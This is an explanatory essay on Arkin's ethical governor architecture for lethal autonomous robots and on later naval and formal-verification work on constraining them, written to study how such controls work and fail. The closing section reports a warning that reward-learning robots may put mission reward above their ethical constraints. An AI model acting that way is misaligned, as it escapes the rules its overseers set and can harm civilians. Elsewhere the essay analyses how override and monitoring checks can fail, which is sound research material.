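# Arkin's Ethical Behavioral Control: Building the Laws of War into a Robot's Behaviors

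## The project of 2006 and 2007: a robot that keeps to the laws of war

Ethical behavioral control is a design rule for armed autonomous robots. It requires engineers to build each behavior that can use lethal force so that it can do so only lawfully. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed it in 2007 as one of four components of a control architecture.

"Lawful" here means complying with both the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The laws of war are the part of international law that regulates the conduct of armed hostilities. They include a duty of discrimination, which is to distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and protected objects, and a duty of proportionality, which is not to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Rules of engagement are a military authority's orders on when,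 where, against whom and how its forces may use force in a given mission. Soldiers learn both sets of rules, and Arkin wanted to write both into the controller of a machine that could fire without a person choosing each shot.

### The Army project

The US Army Research Office paid for the work under a contract that began on 1 July 2006. The final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), described a three-year project to find out what people thought of robots that kill and to build what Arkin called an artificial "conscience", a set of limits on the robot's actions taken from the laws of war, the rules of engagement and other requirements. The project employed Arkin for a tenth of his time, three graduate students at half time and one undergraduate.

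The opinion survey ran online and closed in October 2007. Of the respondents, 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in open warfare or covert operations. Two thirds wanted stricter ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 59% thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The sample did not represent the general public, since only 11% of respondents were women and the typical respondent was a man in his 20s or 30s. He also already liked robots, which makes the 56% more striking.

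The second task produced the architecture, which Arkin described in 2007 in a long technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Georgia Tech report GIT-GVU-07-11). Three conference papers covered the same material in 2008. The third part, on the architecture, appeared in January, and the first two, on the philosophy and the mathematics, appeared in March. Arkin's book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* followed in May 2009.

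### Why a robot might do better than a soldier

The hypothesis behind the engineering, as Arkin told *The New York Times* in November 2008, was that intelligent robots can behave more ethically on the battlefield than humans currently can. He expected a robot to break the law less often than the soldiers it would fight beside or replace, but not to be perfect.

Arkin gave six reasons, which *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a later essay drawn mostly from the book, sets out in order. The first is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether the figure in a doorway has a rifle may shoot because he could be killed if he waits. A commander can accept the loss of a robot, so the robot can wait. Engineers can also build it without the anger and fear that push people towards crimes in combat. Before firing, it could combine information from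 many sensors and intelligence sources far faster than a person can.

The other three reasons are less familiar. Arkin expected robots to get better sensors than human eyes and ears, such as radar that works through walls. He thought they could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to bend new information until it fits what they already believe. In his view, this probably played a part when the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Finally, a robot working with soldiers could report violations by anyone in the team, and its presence alone might discourage some.

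Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Robots already felt no fear in 2007, but Arkin was only forecasting that their sensors would one day pick out combatants better than a soldier can. The first reason depends partly on that forecast, because a robot that can risk waiting gains nothing from it if it is wrongly certain.

For the human side of the comparison, he relied on a survey of American troops in Iraq, published by the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General as *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The team anonymously surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between 28 August and 3 October 2006. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, it was the fourth such survey of the war and the first to ask about battlefield ethics. The torture figures below also come from that article, and the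 other figures are among the twelve findings that Arkin copied into his essay.

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
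| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking someone, or damaging Iraqi property, when it was not necessary. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so as those with low levels, and the same was true of soldiers who had seen heavy combat or screened positive for a mental-health problem. This finding supports Arkin's argument most, because it links misconduct to states that a robot does not have.

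Based on the same numbers, the survey team recommended better training in battlefield ethics, according to the Army's news release, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007). Arkin, however, concluded that it is unrealistic to expect normal people, even trained ones, to keep to the laws of war amid the horror of a battlefield.

The survey only partly supports that argument. It recorded what troops admitted and what they thought, and the acting Army surgeon general, Gale Pollock, insisted at the time that they were not acting on their thoughts about torture. More importantly, the 10% figure covers blows and property damage, not unlawful killing, and the rate of unlawful killing is needed to compare soldiers with a robot whose lethal force is under control. Arkin's essay also lists causes of war crimes from the military literature. A robot would be free of some, such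 as revenge and frustration, but unclear orders and the lack of a clearly defined enemy would be at least as much of a problem for a robot as for a soldier.

### Behaviors and how a robot combines them

Arkin had written a textbook on behavior-based robotics in 1998, and his architecture for lethal robots grew out of that field. Its basic idea is that a robot does not have to build a complete picture of the world and then plan every movement from it. Engineers can instead give it a number of small rules, each of which connects something the robot senses to something it does, and let all of them run at once. Each rule is a behavior:

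β(s) → r

Here s is a stimulus and r is the response. A stimulus has two parts, a class (such as "obstacle") and a certainty λ that what the robot senses belongs to that class. If λ is below a threshold τ, the behavior produces no response. For a wheeled robot, r is a movement with a direction and a strength.

Several behaviors will usually be active together, and they may pull in different directions. The robot therefore needs a way to get from many responses to one action:

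ρ = C(G * B(S))

S is the list of everything the robot senses at that moment, and B(S) is the list of responses that its behaviors produce. G is a list of gains, numbers that set how much each behavior counts, and the asterisk means multiplying the strength of each response by its own gain. C is the coordination function, which combines the weighted responses or chooses among them. The result, ρ, is the overt response, which is what the robot finally does.

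Suppose a delivery robot is heading for a doorway straight ahead, and a chair stands in its path, slightly to the right. Each behavior's response can be a pair of numbers, the first for movement forward and the second for movement to the left. The door-seeking behavior produces (1, 0). The obstacle-avoidance behavior produces (−0.2, 0.4), a small movement backward and a larger one to the left. The engineers have given the first behavior a gain of 1 and the second a gain of 2, so the weighted responses are (1, 0) and (−0.4, 0.8). If the coordination function simply adds them, the overt response is (0.6, 0.8), and the robot veers about 53 degrees to the left without changing speed. Once the robot is past the chair, the avoidance behavior has no stimulus and produces no response, so the robot turns back toward the door.

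Instead of adding the responses, a coordination function might give avoidance priority, so that the robot carries out only the avoidance response whenever an obstacle is near. The choice matters because with addition the robot can do something that none of its behaviors produced, as in the example, where neither rule had (0.6, 0.8) as its response.

The 2007 architecture is a hybrid of this approach and an older one. A "deliberative" layer plans the mission, and "reactive" behaviors handle moment-to-moment control. The relevant difference between an armed robot and the delivery robot is that some of the armed robot's responses fire a weapon.

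### The constraint set

To decide which of those responses are lawful, Arkin gathers the relevant law and orders into a constraint set. Some of the constraints are prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and block a lethal response in a given situation. For example, the robot may not fire on an ambulance or on a soldier who has surrendered. The others are obligations, such as an order to engage enemy tanks inside a marked zone. These come from the rules of engagement and require a lethal response in a given situation.

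The robot may use lethal force only if at least one obligation requires it and no prohibition forbids it. This leaves the robot less discretion than a soldier often has, since a soldier may be permitted to fire without being obliged to.

No list of constraints will cover every situation in a war, so Arkin adds a closed-world rule that forbids the robot to use lethal force in any situation the constraint set does not cover. Strictly speaking, this already follows from the need for an obligation, because a situation outside the constraint set contains none, but the rule makes this sensible default explicit. It does not protect against mistakes of perception. If the robot classifies a farmer with a shovel as a rifleman, the controller will treat the situation as covered by the constraint set, and the rule will not apply.

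With the constraint set in place, Arkin can sort the robot's possible overt responses. Calling the set of all of them P, he defines four sets within it:

- P_lethal contains all lethal responses.
- P_l-ethical contains the lethal responses that satisfy the constraint set in the situation at hand.
- P_l-unethical contains all the other lethal responses, so it equals P_lethal − P_l-ethical.
- P_permissible contains everything except the unethical lethal responses, so it equals P − P_l-unethical.

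"Ethical" in these names means only lawful under the constraint set. Which set a response belongs to also depends on the situation. Firing at a tank may be in P_l-ethical at one moment and in P_l-unethical a minute later, when the crew has climbed out with their hands up.

The formal scheme is about killing, and it counts every non-lethal response as permissible. Its four sets would therefore not limit most of the misconduct that 10% of the troops admitted to in the Surgeon General's survey, the kicking and the needless damage to property. This is odd, since the survey is part of the argument for the robot. A designer could add constraints for such acts.

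### Where the four components act

The controller's task is now easy to state: whatever the robot senses, the overt response must lie in P_permissible. Arkin allows for three ways of dealing with an unethical lethal response. The controller can cancel it, replace it with a permissible one, or never generate it in the first place. He divides the work among four components, three of which act along the path from sensing to action:

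sensing → behaviors (ethical behavioral control) → coordination function → overt response → ethical governor → action → ethical adaptor

Ethical behavioral control acts on the robot's individual behaviors so that none can generate an unlawful lethal response. The ethical governor checks the overt response just before the robot carries it out, and blocks or changes it if it is unlawful. After a suspected violation, the ethical adaptor tightens the robot's restrictions, partly through a simulated guilt value. The responsibility advisor sits between the robot and its operators, and makes the operators acknowledge responsibility before a mission and whenever they override a constraint.

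Arkin's group went on to build prototypes of the governor, the adaptor and the advisor. In the later essay, which cites events of July 2010, Arkin still listed mechanisms for keeping a robot's behaviors within rigorously defined ethical boundaries among the "daunting problems remaining". Ethical behavioral control was meant to provide those mechanisms.

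## The 2007 design: behaviors that cannot produce an unlawful lethal response

Arkin took the idea for these mechanisms from the training of soldiers, drawing on Mark Martins, a US Army lawyer. In *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (1994), Martins argued that the Army was teaching rules of engagement the wrong way.

Martins worried about two opposite failures. In Beirut in 1983, marine sentries who had received contradictory rules reacted too hesitantly to an approaching truck bomb, which killed 241 marines and sailors. In Somalia in 1993, a soldier shot dead a fleeing, unarmed civilian and later claimed that he had fired a warning shot, as his rules allowed. Martins thought both failures were made more likely by the Army's "legislative" model, in which headquarters writes new rules for each operation, lawyers brief the troops on them, and prosecutors deal with violations. Soldiers have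 to interpret the text much as a business executive interprets the tax code, but they may have to do it under fire.

Martins instead proposed a "training" model, in which soldiers would learn one short set of standing principles and rehearse them in realistic scenarios until they came to mind under stress. The Army already taught soldiers to clear a jammed rifle this way, with a six-letter memory aid and repeated practice. Martins also drew on psychological findings that working memory holds only five to nine items and that people under stress fall back on patterns they already know.

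His standing principles form the word RAMP, and Arkin copied them into his 2007 report:

- **R**eturn fire with aimed fire. A soldier may always repel a hostile act with necessary force.
- **A**nticipate attack. A soldier may use force first, but only on clear signs of hostile intent.
- **M**easure the amount of force, if time and circumstances permit, and use only what is needed to protect lives and accomplish the mission.
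- **P**rotect with deadly force only human life and any property that the commander has designated.

The analogy between a drilled soldier and a robot is fairly loose. Martins wanted soldiers to memorize only a few rules because human memory is limited, but a controller could check a thousand constraints before each shot. His soldiers would also acquire judgment through practice, whereas Arkin's engineers would write the rules in advance, which is closer to legislation. RAMP's first rule is largely a right of self-defense, which matters less for a machine that need not protect itself.

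Arkin wanted the rule to act at the same point in a robot's behaviors as it does in a well-trained soldier. The rule already shapes which actions occur to the soldier, so he does not decide to shoot and then look up whether he may.

### A condition on every behavior

In course slides that share Arkin's title *Governing Lethal Behavior*, Gordon Briggs (2010) explained the design by analogy to a steam engine. The ethical governor is like the device that slows the engine when it runs too fast, while ethical behavioral control is like not shoveling in too much coal to begin with.

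The design goal is that every lethal response the system can produce is a lawful one. In the notation for the robot's overt responses, this amounts to P_lethal = P_l-ethical. To get there, Arkin puts a condition on each behavior:

{∀ s_j | β_i(s_j) → (r_ij ∉ R_l-unethical)}

This means that for every stimulus s_j that behavior β_i can receive, the response r_ij is not an unlawful lethal response. R_l-unethical is the counterpart of P_l-unethical for the responses of single behaviors, before the coordination function acts on them. The condition covers every stimulus the robot could meet, including those nobody thought to test, so a good record in trials is not enough to establish it. Engineers would have to show from the construction of the behavior that no input leads to an unlawful lethal response.

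A robot with no lethal behavior trivially satisfies both the goal and the condition, since it produces no lethal responses. So does an armed robot that ignores every obligation to fire. The formulas cover only safety, and a designer can always satisfy them by further restricting when the robot fires. Arkin also wanted the robot to be able to carry out its mission, but the condition doesn't require that.

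The condition also requires a lethal behavior's stimulus to include every fact that the constraints depend on, such as who is nearby and whether the crew has surrendered. This makes the behavior much larger than a rule that steers a delivery robot around a chair. If the only stimulus were "enemy tank, certainty 0.97", the input would be the same whether the tank stood in an empty field or next to a crowded bus. Firing may be lawful in the first case and unlawful in the second, so a behavior that fires on that input will sometimes fire unlawfully.

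### From identification to damage assessment

The 2007 report sketches how such a behavior might look in an example called "Engage Enemy Target". It is an assemblage, a group of behaviors that engineers package so that they work as one. Each of its steps has a legal test attached:

1. Identify the target. Is this person or object a lawful target, and do the rules of engagement oblige the robot to engage it?
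2. Select a weapon and a firing pattern. Does any available option avoid excessive civilian harm and unnecessary force? If none does, the robot may not fire.
3. Assess the damage. What condition is the target in now?
4. Re-engage or stop. Is it still a lawful target, and is more force still necessary?

The tests are close to the protocol in Arkin's 2009 book, in which the robot must establish military necessity, distinguish combatants from noncombatants as well as it can, and then use the minimum force required.

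Identification depends on the certainty λ and the threshold τ, and the result falls into one of three bands. With invented numbers, suppose that τ is 0.95 for the class "combatant":

| Certainty λ | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0.97 | Treats the person as a candidate target and goes on to the other legal tests |
| 0.90 | Withholds lethal force and gathers more information |
| 0.40 | Treats the person as a noncombatant and does not engage |

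In the middle band, a robot can keep looking when a soldier might feel he has to shoot, because the robot does not need to protect itself. Somebody also has to set the boundary between the middle and lowest bands, but a mistake there is less serious because the robot does not shoot in either.

Even if the 0.97 is accurate, three in a hundred such people are not combatants. If the robot fires on one of them, the behavior has still responded correctly to its stimulus. "Cannot produce an unlawful lethal response" therefore describes how the behavior uses the information it gets, and whether λ is reliable is a separate problem.

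#### The wounded man in the Apache scenario

One of Arkin's test scenarios comes from the video of an American Apache helicopter in Iraq. The crew fired on a group of men, saw that one was wounded, and fired on him again. The laws of war forbid attacking a wounded man who can no longer defend himself and does nothing hostile.

In Arkin's assemblage, the damage assessment should detect the man's condition after the first burst. A prohibition then applies, he ceases to be a target, and the assemblage has to stop. This requires the step after damage assessment to lead back to the legal tests and not straight to firing. The robot must also now check the man's condition as well as his identity, because he may be as certainly a member of the enemy force as he was a minute earlier.

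Ignoring every stimulus whose λ is below τ is dangerous for the class "wounded", although it is cautious for the class "combatant". If the robot assigns an 80% probability to a man being incapacitated and τ is 95%, it will ignore his wound and may shoot him. Engineers can avoid this by applying the threshold to the class "combatant who is still in the fight". An 80% chance that he is incapacitated then leaves λ at 0.20 or less, far below the threshold for firing.

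#### The threshold in the Korean demilitarized zone

In another scenario, an armed sentry robot watches the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea. Civilians are not allowed there and have plenty of warning to stay out, so a person inside the zone is much more likely to be a combatant than a person in a city street is. Arkin uses the case to show that τ depends on context. A threshold too low for a street full of civilians may be acceptable in a closed military area.

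This is reasonable, but the designer has to be careful not to count the location twice. Suppose a sensor reading is nine times as likely to come from a combatant as from a civilian. On a street where one person in ten is a combatant, the reading brings λ to 0.50. In a zone where nine in ten are, the same reading brings λ to about 0.99, which passes a threshold of 0.95 without any change to τ. Lowering τ is a rough way to account for the location if λ comes from the sensors alone. But if λ already takes the location into account, lowering τ as well lets the robot kill on weaker evidence.

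Context cannot remove a prohibition either. A North Korean soldier who crosses the zone to defect belongs to the class "combatant", but the robot may not fire at him once he surrenders.

### Why lawful parts need not make a lawful whole

Even if engineers meet the condition for every behavior, they have constrained only the separate responses, r. The coordination function turns those responses into the robot's final action, ρ, which is what the law governs.

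If the robot chooses one behavior's response and discards the others, its overt response is lawful, at least at that moment, because none of the responses that the behaviors produced is unlawful in the current situation. Even then, a gain of 2 could turn a proportionate use of force into an excessive one. The simplest safe choice is to fix the gain of every lethal response at 1.

Blending is worse because it can turn two lawful responses into an unlawful one. Suppose one behavior aims at a combatant at 10° and another aims, with equal strength, at a combatant at 50°. If the coordination function adds them, as the delivery robot's did with its two movements, the robot fires at 30°, where a civilian is standing. Averaging is only safe when everything between two lawful options is also lawful, and that does not hold for directions of fire.

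A competent engineer would not average two aims, and a ban on blending lethal responses would close this particular gap. But that ban would have to be added separately, because the condition on behaviors does not include it. Arkin's definitions make the problem easy to miss. In a 2009 passage that Briggs reproduces, a set of overt lethal responses (ρ) counts as ethical if the lethal responses of the individual behaviors (r) satisfy the constraints. This assumes that individual responses that satisfy the constraints always combine into an overt response that does too, which is the step that fails in the example.

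Choosing one response at a time does not solve a separate problem, which is that shots judged proportionate individually can together kill too many civilians. Suppose that destroying a fuel depot would justify at most six civilian deaths, a number used only for illustration because the law supplies none. The depot takes five strikes to destroy, and each strike will probably kill two civilians. Before each strike, a behavior with no memory compares two deaths with the full value of the depot, finds them proportionate, and fires. If each strike kills two civilians, the total is ten, four more than the depot would justify.

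Adding a running total to the stimulus is not enough. After three strikes the total reaches six and the robot stops, having killed six people for little gain, since the depot is still standing. The robot has to estimate the harm of the whole attack before the first strike. A condition on individual reactive behaviors cannot make that estimate, which requires planning and so belongs to the deliberative layer.

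Arkin left both coordination and sequences to future work. In a passage that Briggs also quotes, he called his proposals for ethical behavioral control "initial thoughts" and expected the method to need more research before engineers could fully formalize it for general use. In the conclusions of the 2007 report, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2008) excerpted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Arkin described these first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

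### What the ethical governor can catch

The governor covers part of the gap because it checks ρ itself. It would find a civilian in the line of fire of the blended shot at 30° and block the response. It could also catch a response that a poorly chosen gain had made too strong.

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan write in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* that when the governor intervenes, it must also notify the deliberative layer, so that it can replan, and warn the operator of a possible violation. If ethical behavioral control and the coordination function both work, the governor should never have an unlawful lethal response to block. Each time it blocks one, the engineers learn that a behavior or the coordination function is faulty.

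The five strikes on the depot are harder to handle, because a governor that evaluates each response separately will approve all five for the same reason the behavior did. To evaluate the strikes together, it would need a record of the attack so far, and preferably a forecast of the rest.

Mistakes about the facts get past both the behaviors and the governor. If the robot classifies a farmer with a shovel as a rifleman with λ = 0.97, the behavior produces a lethal response, and the governor permits it based on the same 0.97. Two checks that each miss one error in a hundred would together miss one in ten thousand if they were independent, but if both rely on the same classification, they still miss one in a hundred of the errors that come from it. Mistakes about the law also get past both, because the governor tests responses against the constraint set that the engineers used to build the behaviors.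 If they left out the rule protecting medics, neither component will enforce it.

Arkin's architecture applies the rules in two places, but both use the same encoding of the rules and the same information about the world. An independent check would need its own sensors or its own classifier, and ideally a separate encoding of the law by different people.

### What engineers can settle in advance

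Ethical behavioral control and the governor both act while the robot is operating, so the labels "design-time" and "run-time" don't distinguish them. During design, engineers decide which facts a behavior takes in, which legal tests it applies, and in what order. The thresholds and the rules of engagement depend on the mission, so someone has to load them before each one. The ethical adaptor can tighten them later.

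Martins's training model has a similar division. In it, soldiers learn the standing rules long before any deployment, and commanders add to them through prepared alert conditions and supplements in a fixed format. In Arkin's robot, the laws of war correspond to the standing rules, and the rules of engagement correspond to the supplements.

Some later changes do not invalidate a proof that a behavior meets the condition. Raising τ for "combatant" only removes lethal responses, so if all of them were lawful before, the remaining ones still are. A new prohibition may make a previously lawful response unlawful, so either the behavior has to read the current constraint set each time it runs or the engineers have to rebuild it. Lowering τ, or adding an obligation to engage a new class of target, can make the robot fire in situations the old proof did not cover, so the engineers would have to redo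 the proof before deploying the robot.

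## From 2008 to 2026: what was programmed, and what others built

Arkin's group built prototypes of the governor, the advisor and the adaptor, but its reports describe no robot whose behaviors met the condition of ethical behavioral control. In the project's final report, dated 24 September 2009, Arkin wrote that the team had finished designing, implementing and testing the architecture, but he listed implementations of only the governor, the advisor and the adaptor's guilt mechanism. The demonstration videos cover the same three. Ethical behavioral control appears only among the design recommendations of 2007.

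Arkin, Ulam and Wagner reviewed the group's results again in the 2012 article *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*. The article describes the governor and adaptor at length but mentions behavioral control only in a diagram caption. The caption refers readers to earlier publications, including the 2009 book, where the method was still unfinished. Neither the final report nor the 2012 article describes an implementation of behavioral control.

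All three prototypes ran in MissionLab, the group's software for specifying and simulating robot missions.

### The governor and the permission to fire

The governor reduces its decision to one yes-or-no value, the permission to fire:

permission = D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ Q

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". D is true if the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Each F is true if a particular prohibition applies, and each O is true if a particular obligation applies. Q is true if some available attack keeps the expected civilian harm within the limit for that target. The formula keeps Arkin's rule that at least one obligation and no prohibition must apply. It also requires that the target is sufficiently identified and that a proportionate attack exists. The governor runs this test only if the mission authorizes lethal force, there is a military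 need for it and a person has accepted responsibility.

The group tested the governor on a simulated fixed-wing drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where its orders require it to attack. The scenario is loosely based on a 2006 event in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor's constraints prohibit attacking targets near cultural landmarks, and the group counted the cemetery as one. The governor blocked the attack and reported the reason.

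In another scenario, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, an apartment building and an occupied taxi. The governor searched combinations of weapons and release points for one that would destroy the convoy with the least civilian harm. It ruled out points from which a bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and chose one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi. The rules allowed this because the group had set the limit on civilian harm above zero.

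In these tests, Arkin and colleagues set the controller to attack every enemy target it identified, so that the governor would have something to block. This behavior, upstream of the governor, was the opposite of what ethical behavioral control requires, so the tests provide no evidence about lawful behaviors. In the convoy scenario, the governor also chose the weapon and how to use it, a job the 2007 sketch had given to the "Engage Enemy Target" assemblage.

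The simulation also supplied the governor with correct facts, including where the hospital was and which vehicles belonged to the enemy. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that identifying targets this accurately was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They demonstrated that the programmed rules gave the intended answers in the scenarios they had chosen.

### The advisor and the override

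Before a mission, the responsibility advisor takes the operator through five steps, which Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, described when they had implemented part of the design:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of the latest training, and a server checks them.
2. The operator chooses from missions that a commander has already approved.
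3. The advisor displays each obligation to use force in plain language, with related cases from the news, and the operator accepts them one at a time.
4. It displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

The advisor then passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor. To test the advisor, an experimenter played an untrained user and prepared two missions, one based on the funeral and the other on the Apache video. The advisor displayed the relevant rules both times, including those on wounded men and prisoners. This tested the software but not whether operators who read these screens make better decisions, which the group left to further experiments.

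The design also lets people override the governor:

final permission = governor's permission XOR operator's override

XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so an override reverses the governor's decision to permit or forbid a shot. Arkin and colleagues wanted to require two people to authorize a forbidden shot, and suggested that it might be wise to leave this option out altogether. They wanted a single operator to be able to stop a permitted shot immediately.

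Taken literally, though, the formula makes the emergency stop dangerous. The governor reevaluates the situation continually. Suppose it permits an attack, the operator stops it, and a moment later a bus full of civilians pulls up beside the target. The governor then withdraws its permission. If the operator's override is still set, XOR turns the two refusals into permission to fire. Engineers could avoid this with a separate stop command that always takes priority. The different safeguards suggest that Arkin and colleagues had two kinds of command in mind, but the formula contains only one.

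### A guilt value that can only rise

The adaptor's guilt value is a number that changes the robot's behavior, without any claim that the robot feels anything. After each attack, the robot estimates the harm it has done and compares it with the harm it expected. If the harm exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, the adaptor adds to the guilt value:

guilt added = a(β − θ)

Here β is a weighted sum of the harm, θ is a threshold set for the robot before the mission, and a is a factor that shrinks as the mission becomes more important. Arkin also uses β for behaviors.

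Arkin and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated helicopter whose maximum guilt was 100. All the numbers were placeholders. Each civilian death had a weight of 1, each step by which civilian deaths exceeded what the target justified had a weight of 50, and each such step of damage to buildings had a weight of 25. The factor a was 0.75. The robot bombed a target expecting no civilian harm, but killed two civilians and badly damaged a building. With no deduction for θ, the calculation was:

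0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This was enough to disable the bombs, which had the lowest guilt limit because they were the most destructive weapons. The robot attacked its next target with missiles and again killed more civilians than it had estimated. Its guilt level reached the maximum, and the adaptor disabled every weapon. The robot could still do reconnaissance, but it could not fire again until people had reviewed the mission or an operator had overridden the adaptor.

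Guilt never falls during a mission, so the adaptor can only remove lethal options, which is the safe direction. But with these weights, it responds mostly to bad estimates. The two deaths contributed only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and the rest came from the excess over what the target justified. If the robot had correctly predicted both deaths and the target had justified them, the comparison would not have triggered any guilt.

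The factor a is harder to defend. It falls to 0.5 on a mission of high importance, so the same attack adds only 38.5 points. But the target's importance has already determined how many deaths count as excessive. Reducing the guilt again because the mission matters lets a robot with poor estimates keep its heavy weapons longer on the missions where it is allowed to do the most harm.

### Why the final check was easier to build

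The group described the governor as a "bolt-on" component between the controller and the motors and weapons. To add it, engineers need access to only one signal, the overt response, and don't have to know how the robot produced it. Ethical behavioral control would have required them to examine or rewrite every behavior that can use lethal force.

The governor is also much easier to demonstrate. An audience can watch the drone find the funeral and propose an attack, then see the governor block it. A robot with lawful behaviors would fly past, and the audience couldn't tell whether those behaviors had prevented an attack or the robot had not detected the soldiers.

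There is a cheap way to make every behavior lawful, at least on paper. Engineers could take an ordinary behavior β and put the legal test inside it:

β′(s) = β(s) if that response is lawful, and no response otherwise

If the test is correct and s contains all the facts it needs, β′ never produces an unlawful lethal response. The group had already programmed most of such a test for the governor. But a robot with ten lethal behaviors would need ten small governors, and still an eleventh at the end because the coordination function can combine lawful responses into an unlawful one. A single check at the end requires less work and covers the action the robot actually takes.

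Ethical behavioral control adds little safety if the governor works. Its advantage is that a behavior designed around the law can look for a lawful way to do its job, while a simple governor can only cancel an unlawful action. This advantage is smaller over the prototype governor, which also searched for a lawful way to bomb the convoy.

### Writing the constraints into naval missions

In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), Brutzman, Davis and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School moved the constraints to an earlier stage, the written orders for a mission. They worked mainly on unmanned submarines, which they chose as an easier setting than Arkin's because there are few civilians underwater, and they did not aim for full autonomy. A vehicle chasing an enemy submarine into a protected marine area, for example, would either abandon the mission or refer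 the decision to a human commander.

They cited Arkin's book as an example of a more speculative approach and did not present their method as a development of his. They said that approach would need computer models of moral reasoning that had not been developed, and a robotic version of guilt. This describes most of his architecture poorly, since the governor applies fairly simple logic to a list of rules. They did not discuss ethical behavioral control, which resembles their own idea of building constraints into the plan.

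Their controller has three levels, modeled on the crew of a submarine. The lowest steers the vehicle, the middle one carries out tasks such as searching an area, and the highest decides which task comes next. At the highest level, a mission is a set of goals with a rule for what to do after each success or failure. Their standard example has five:

| Goal | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
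| 1. Search area A | Go to 2 | Go to 3 |
| 2. Take a sample in area A | Go to 3 | Go to 5 |
| 3. Search area B | Go to 4 | Go to 4 |
| 4. Meet another vehicle in area C | Go to 5 | Go to 5 |
| 5. Return to the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission aborted |

Brutzman and colleagues added ethical constraints to this plan, which must hold before a goal begins and throughout it. A violation counts as a failure of the goal, and the plan already specifies what happens when a goal fails. In a later version of the mission, the vehicle had to stay either 1,000 meters from shipping lanes or at least 20 meters deep, and it had to keep 1,000 meters away from any ship it detected.

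Because the plan is finite and has no loops, people can test all of it. The five goals allow only 18 sequences of success and failure, and a tester could go through them in an hour. In the group's tests, a tester played the vehicle and typed in whether each goal was ethically possible and whether it had succeeded. When the tester answered that neither search was ethically possible, the program aborted the mission.

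This guarantee covers every case, which Arkin's prototypes never achieved, though it applies one level above the behaviors. The tests establish that the mission takes the right branch after the vehicle reports a violation, but the group assumed that the vehicle would report it. The middle level, where behaviors such as searching an area run, contains loops, and the vehicle could encounter endlessly many different seabeds, so the group could not test that level exhaustively. Instead, it proposed a time limit, after which an unfinished search counts as a failed goal. Where Arkin sets a condition on each behavior, the naval design relies on commanders already trusting the vehicle to carry out its basic tasks.

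### From testing to proof

In 2015 Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Alan Winfield applied formal verification to a robot's ethical choices in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. Their robot had a governor called a consequence engine, which predicts the outcome of each available action and uses a set of ethical rules to choose among them. They used model checking, in which software works through every state that a program can reach, to verify that the engine chooses correctly under those rules. The proof doesn't cover the predictions, so if the engine wrongly predicts that a person will stop before walking into a hole, it can apply its rules correctly and still let the person fall.

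In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) from the naval group gave each goal a third possible result besides success and failure, which applies when the vehicle recognizes that it is about to violate a constraint. The planner can then have the mission continue differently after an ethical problem than after a broken sensor. They also translated missions into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations that reasoning software can check. They say the software can prove that no way of carrying out a mission leads a vehicle to break its constraints.

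The proof depends on a relation called "canIdentify", which links a vehicle to each constraint whose violation it can recognize in advance. If an engineer wrongly records that a vehicle can recognize hospital ships, the proof will still succeed. Brutzman and colleagues openly assumed that the robot could interpret its situation well enough to recognize a violation in advance, and they left the definition of an imminent violation outside the model.

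The ontology language they chose also caused difficulty because, unlike Arkin's closed-world rule, it treats anything not stated as possibly true. Suppose a rule requires every mission with lethal force to have a human authorization, and a planner forgets to include one. The reasoning software may infer that an unnamed authorization exists instead of reporting an error. This is the wrong default for a safety check, and the group was exploring another language to avoid it.

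The tools were also less complete than the paper might suggest. The group published example missions on the project's website, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, including rescuing a sailor overboard, tracking a lifeboat and defending a merchant ship from pirates. Its queries for each mission listed the goals, found the first one and looked for loops, but the group left checking for the necessary ethical constraints to future queries. A program demonstrated in December 2020 could test every variation of a mission, but that year the group named large-scale simulation and field experiments as the next steps. The group's earlier submarines had gone to sea without ethical constraints.

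### Robots that learn what to do

These proofs work only if people have written down the plan or the rules for choosing. A robot that learns from rewards has neither in a readable form. Brutzman and colleagues warned that such a robot may put its mission reward above ethical behavior, and that proving anything about it is harder. They saw some progress in work by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, who constrained a reward-based planner to obey principles such as the Golden Rule.

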